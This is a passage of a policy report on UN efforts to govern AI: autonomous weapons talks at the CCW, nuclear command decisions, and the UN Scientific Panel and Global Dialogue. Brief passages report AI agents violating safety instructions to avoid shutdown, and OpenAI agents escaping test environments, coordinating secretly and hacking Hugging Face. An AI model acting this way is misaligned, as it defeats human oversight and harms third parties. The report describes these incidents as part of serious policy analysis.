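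The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution on these weapons in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it after supporting similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no and China abstained. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so not all 163 votes were for a treaty.

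Governments came to the conference with very different plans. The table compares three proposals with the eventual decision.

| Plan | Intended result | Timetable | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
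| Elmer Schialer of Peru, designated to chair the relevant committee | New protocol | Draft by 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision of 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### The conference of 16–21 November

Guterres urged states in a video message to move towards negotiating "a legally binding instrument" with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but with six weeks of the year left he was asking states to begin negotiating. The Associated Press described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which fits this message but not his earlier appeals.

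Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the dispute concerned the European Union's right to speak. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they met informally all week and could not formally review the convention. Russia had used similar tactics in 2024, when it would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will reported that the following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes.

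The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a midweek count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters also put support at about 100 states. Some of these governments were less committed than others. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, European and NATO states, China and Iran expressed "support or willingness" for a protocol. Still, states open to binding rules were clearly a majority of the conference.

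The text grew weaker during the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account, though Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Schialer's "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By about two in the morning, states were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three neither was left in the text.

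The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts are to study how existing humanitarian law applies, which measures would help states to follow it and whether the law needs further development. They must then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet in March and again in August and September 2027, and report in 2028.

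Switzerland's foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). That is partly right, because the experts may now draft the instrument itself and not only its elements. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result in 2028, and neither had to accept any new limit on its weapons to get this outcome.

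Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. The United States wanted a different kind of agreement, but Russia did not seem to want any agreement.

### South Korea's part

The Guardian and Politico both listed South Korea, which had chaired the September 2025 debate, among the states resisting binding rules in Geneva. The Guardian's list, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, also includes Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Politico's list came from two EU diplomats and also includes the United States, Britain, Japan, Turkey and Israel.

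Politico distinguished the opponents of binding rules from France, which wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany, which backed an "international instrument". The Guardian's list therefore seems to mix opponents with governments seeking a compromise. South Korea appears on both lists, so it probably did oppose binding rules, but neither account includes a South Korean statement that would show how firmly.

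The position would be consistent with South Korea's earlier diplomacy, which has mostly promoted voluntary principles for military AI. South Korea also faces a heavily armed neighbour that voted against the October resolution.

### Decisions on nuclear weapons

Guterres's request that humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons had better prospects, because several nuclear powers had already promised this. The United States, Britain and France made the promise in 2022, at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision. These are political statements, so a later government can drop them without breaking a treaty.

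The same powers have been much less willing to let the General Assembly develop the subject. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already accepted that a human should make the final decision, so it can hardly have objected to that. But the resolution covered the wider system that informs and transmits the decision, where nuclear states want to keep their freedom of action.

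That wider system matters because it affects the information a human has when making a decision. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he sensed that a real attack would involve many more. If an officer's screen showed only an AI system's confident conclusion, the officer would still make the decision but might have less information with which to question that conclusion.

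### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Many military uses of AI fall outside the Geneva talks. The experts' description does not cover software that proposes a building as a target if an officer approves the strike and its timing. Yet the officer may have little time to think. Bot Mutiny cites investigative reports that the American military aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared that work equally, each would have six minutes per decision.

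The General Assembly took up this wider field in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. States affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked Guterres to gather governments' views, mainly on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. In his 2025 report, he recommended the dedicated and inclusive process that he later urged on the Council. The Assembly responded late that year by providing for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, without a mandate to negotiate rules.

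Summits on responsible military AI have produced non-binding texts. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined. Since none of these texts was binding, the prospect of legal obligations cannot be the only reason the major powers declined to endorse them.

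## Whether the UN should coordinate AI governance

The United States and Russia both voted against negotiating on autonomous weapons, but they disagree about the UN's role in civilian AI. Russia welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, while the United States sees them as a step towards foreign control of its industry. Guterres told the Council that the two bodies would connect science with policy, let every country take part and limit the growth of separate and sometimes incompatible rules.

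### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of the resolution, gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and not as representatives of governments. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

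The Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must give governments one summary report a year that is useful for policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add shorter briefs on specific topics. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, take part in discussions with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

Sessions of the Global Dialogue last up to two days and alternate between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society attend, and two co-chairs write a summary.

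The Assembly gave neither body new money. UN staff support both from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may contribute if their contributions are made public. Disclosure is important because an AI company could in principle help fund the panel that assesses its products.

### The exclusion of military AI

In the preamble, the Assembly limited the resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain".

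Negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June draft, only implied it by describing the Global Digital Compact as an agreement on non-military matters. The next draft excluded military uses from the resolution's scope, and the final text extended the limit to everything the two bodies do.

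The bodies that Guterres asked states to support therefore cannot help much with his first priority. Negotiators in Geneva could use a neutral assessment of how reliably a munition can tell a military truck from a civilian one, but the Panel has no mandate to write one. The boundary between military and civilian AI is also awkward, because armies can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. The Panel may report that such a model ignores instructions, but may not examine what happens when an officer uses it to choose targets.

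### Appointing the Panel

The open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 people Guterres had recommended, by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

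Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Ukraine could not vote against that nominee alone because the Assembly voted on the whole list.

The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Their co-chairs are Bengio, who briefed the Council in 2025, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

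Political appointment gives the Panel a standing with governments that a group of volunteers would lack, but it also invites suspicion. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. That seems a sensible safeguard, since readers could then see whether a disputed finding had been softened and why.

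### The charge of centralized control

Before the February vote, the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

Very little in the resolution supports this charge, or Kratsios's earlier one of "centralized control". Neither body can license a model, inspect a laboratory, demand data from a company or fine anyone. A government could ignore every report without breaking any rule. The UN Charter also lets the Assembly start studies to promote international cooperation in economic, social, cultural, educational and health matters. AI affects all of these, so creating a panel to review research on it is an ordinary use of the Assembly's powers.

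The American worry makes more sense if it is about what these bodies might lead to. In September 2026, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The resolution does leave some room for the two bodies' role to change. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Governments will use the result in a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly, where the United States has no veto, may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

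Climate policy is a fair precedent for this concern. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess research, and four years later they adopted a framework treaty. But the treaty bound only the states that joined it, so the UN could not gain control over American AI companies this way unless the United States agreed.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that bodies which only assess and discuss cannot regulate anyone. This is true, and governments designed the bodies that way. How much it matters depends on why a country has no rules. A report won't persuade a government that doesn't want to regulate. But most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found. They need a trustworthy assessment before they can write sensible rules.

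### What the Panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. According to the report's web page, its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time it is clear.

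Much of the report concerns inequality. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

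The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some agents had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

Reviewers disagreed about the report's value. Fudan University in Shanghai published an assessment praising how quickly experts from different countries and disciplines had agreed on core issues. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, so laws based on it could overlook them too. The definition does describe machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning a developer. This could mislead a legislator who read only the definition, which is a reason to fix it in the next edition. But elsewhere in the report,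 as Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

The Panel's next publication, a brief released on 21 September 2026, was a better test of whether it could connect science with policy. It covered an incident that July in which, according to the Center on International Cooperation, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

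In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The deeper concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

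Two days later France, which held the presidency, convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France may well have planned the meeting before it saw the brief, but ministers had a current scientific assessment, which they had lacked in 2025.

The Panel still has no right to see a company's logs or unreleased models, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers disclose. This seriously limits its ability to investigate incidents, and the independence Guterres requested for it would not give it that access.

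### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British government project. As chair, he has ultimate responsibility for the report's text. The interim edition, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), reviewed research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

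The UN Panel and the British project both cover capabilities, misuse and loss of control. The Panel also covers farming, education, jobs, culture and child safety, and its members are collectively responsible for their report. They must present it to governments every year, while the UN schedules no such presentation for the British project.

Some duplication is useful when it lets one group of scientists catch another's mistakes. This works less well when the same person chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them shouldn't count as two fully independent findings. The safety report could reasonably cover frontier risks in depth, while the Panel draws on it and spends more of its time on questions that matter to countries without frontier developers.

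### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Other estimates range from 2,200 to more than 4,200.

The United States sent only one official to the meeting, at assistant-secretary level, from the Commerce Department, according to 留白 (2026), *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国”*, an article in the Chinese outlet Guancha relaying Christian Science Monitor reporting. China sent senior officials. Linda Bonyo, who founded a Kenyan legal organization, said she and her colleagues used to hold online meetings in the afternoon so that Americans could join, but now hold them in the morning to suit China. One organizer's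 timetable is limited evidence, and a Chinese outlet had reason to highlight it. But it does show a disadvantage of staying away, because other people carry on and adjust to whoever attends.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of emerging agreement, listed by the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
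- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and need sustained investment.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The speeches appear to weaken the point about human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights law. The scholars concluded that human rights divide governments and that access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

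Every member has to accept the wording of a group statement, so leaving out human rights does not prove opposition to them. Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 in the February debate, raised human rights when it spoke for itself in Geneva. But if the bloc leaves rights out to keep its members together, a universal forum will have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

Guterres's second aim has therefore progressed the most. Small countries that G7 leaders never invite had a formal place in the discussion, and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the next Dialogue with South Korea in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Taking part gives small countries a say in the agenda, but not in what the leading companies build.

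### Whether fragmentation has fallen

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that governments were already discussing AI in the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and a series of summits. The Dialogue added another meeting, which lends some support to the complaint about bureaucracy, although two days a year and a small secretariat are a modest burden.

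The Dialogue could reduce fragmentation by making different countries' rules compatible. Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads chest X-rays in Kenya, Brazil and France. Each country's regulator may require a different test to prove that the software works. If the regulators agreed to accept results from one well-designed test, the countries could keep their own laws and the company could avoid repeating the work. Kenya might also get the product sooner. The Assembly included this kind of compatibility among the Dialogue's topics, but the first meeting did not produce such an agreement.

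Meanwhile, the major powers have kept building their own arrangements. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and offered partners "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to global governance, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. The two countries are moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

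The two rivals did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026. Together they have about 90% of the supercomputing power the Panel counted, so this deal may do more for safety than a statement by 163 delegations. But it excludes all other countries, and Guterres wanted a universal forum so that they would be included.

Countries may find it easier to cooperate on technical work. During the same week in Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, announced a working group on standards for trustworthy AI agents. According to 留白, an official told the Christian Science Monitor that the American government had approved the group's creation but had not joined it. The UN's own work on AI remains spread across many bodies, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, so the organization also has some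 internal coordinating to do.

The next co-chairs have a harder job than the first. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first co-chairs as admitting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. A summary can record these differences, but governments must settle some of them to reach common understandings.

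### Money for developing countries

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Guterres returned to his proposal for voluntary financing. He said a few wealthy countries or billionaires should not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). He called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

Dividing that equally among the 134 countries in the Group of 77 would give each about $22 million. That could train thousands of officials and engineers, or pay for shared access to computers, but it would not let a country build a leading model. The fund's best use is probably regional, with several countries sharing one computing centre and collecting data in languages that commercial developers neglect.

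Pledges matter more than the target. CADE notes that in September the summary of the Dialogue still contained calls for greater investment in computing power, data and skills, which suggests donors were not yet providing money on the scale Guterres wanted. American companies are among the richest potential donors, but the US government has its own plan to sell AI systems abroad.

### Principles for information integrity

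Guterres's third priority is based on the UN Global Principles for Information Integrity, which he launched in June 2024. The principles call on technology companies to move away from business models that reward false or hateful content, and to give researchers access to data. They also call on advertisers to check what their money supports, and on governments to protect journalists and avoid shutting down the internet.

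The principles are voluntary and came with no system for checking compliance, so it is hard to tell whether any platform has behaved differently in a war because of them. The most visible follow-up has been an initiative against climate disinformation, which Brazil, the UN and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) started in November 2024. In January 2025, by contrast, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States.

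The problem has grown since then. The Scientific Panel's July 2026 report warned that AI makes persuasive and misleading content easier to produce at scale. An armed group can now fake a recording of a mediator in minutes, and the principles created no emergency channel for the mediator to get platforms to trace the recording before the talks collapse.
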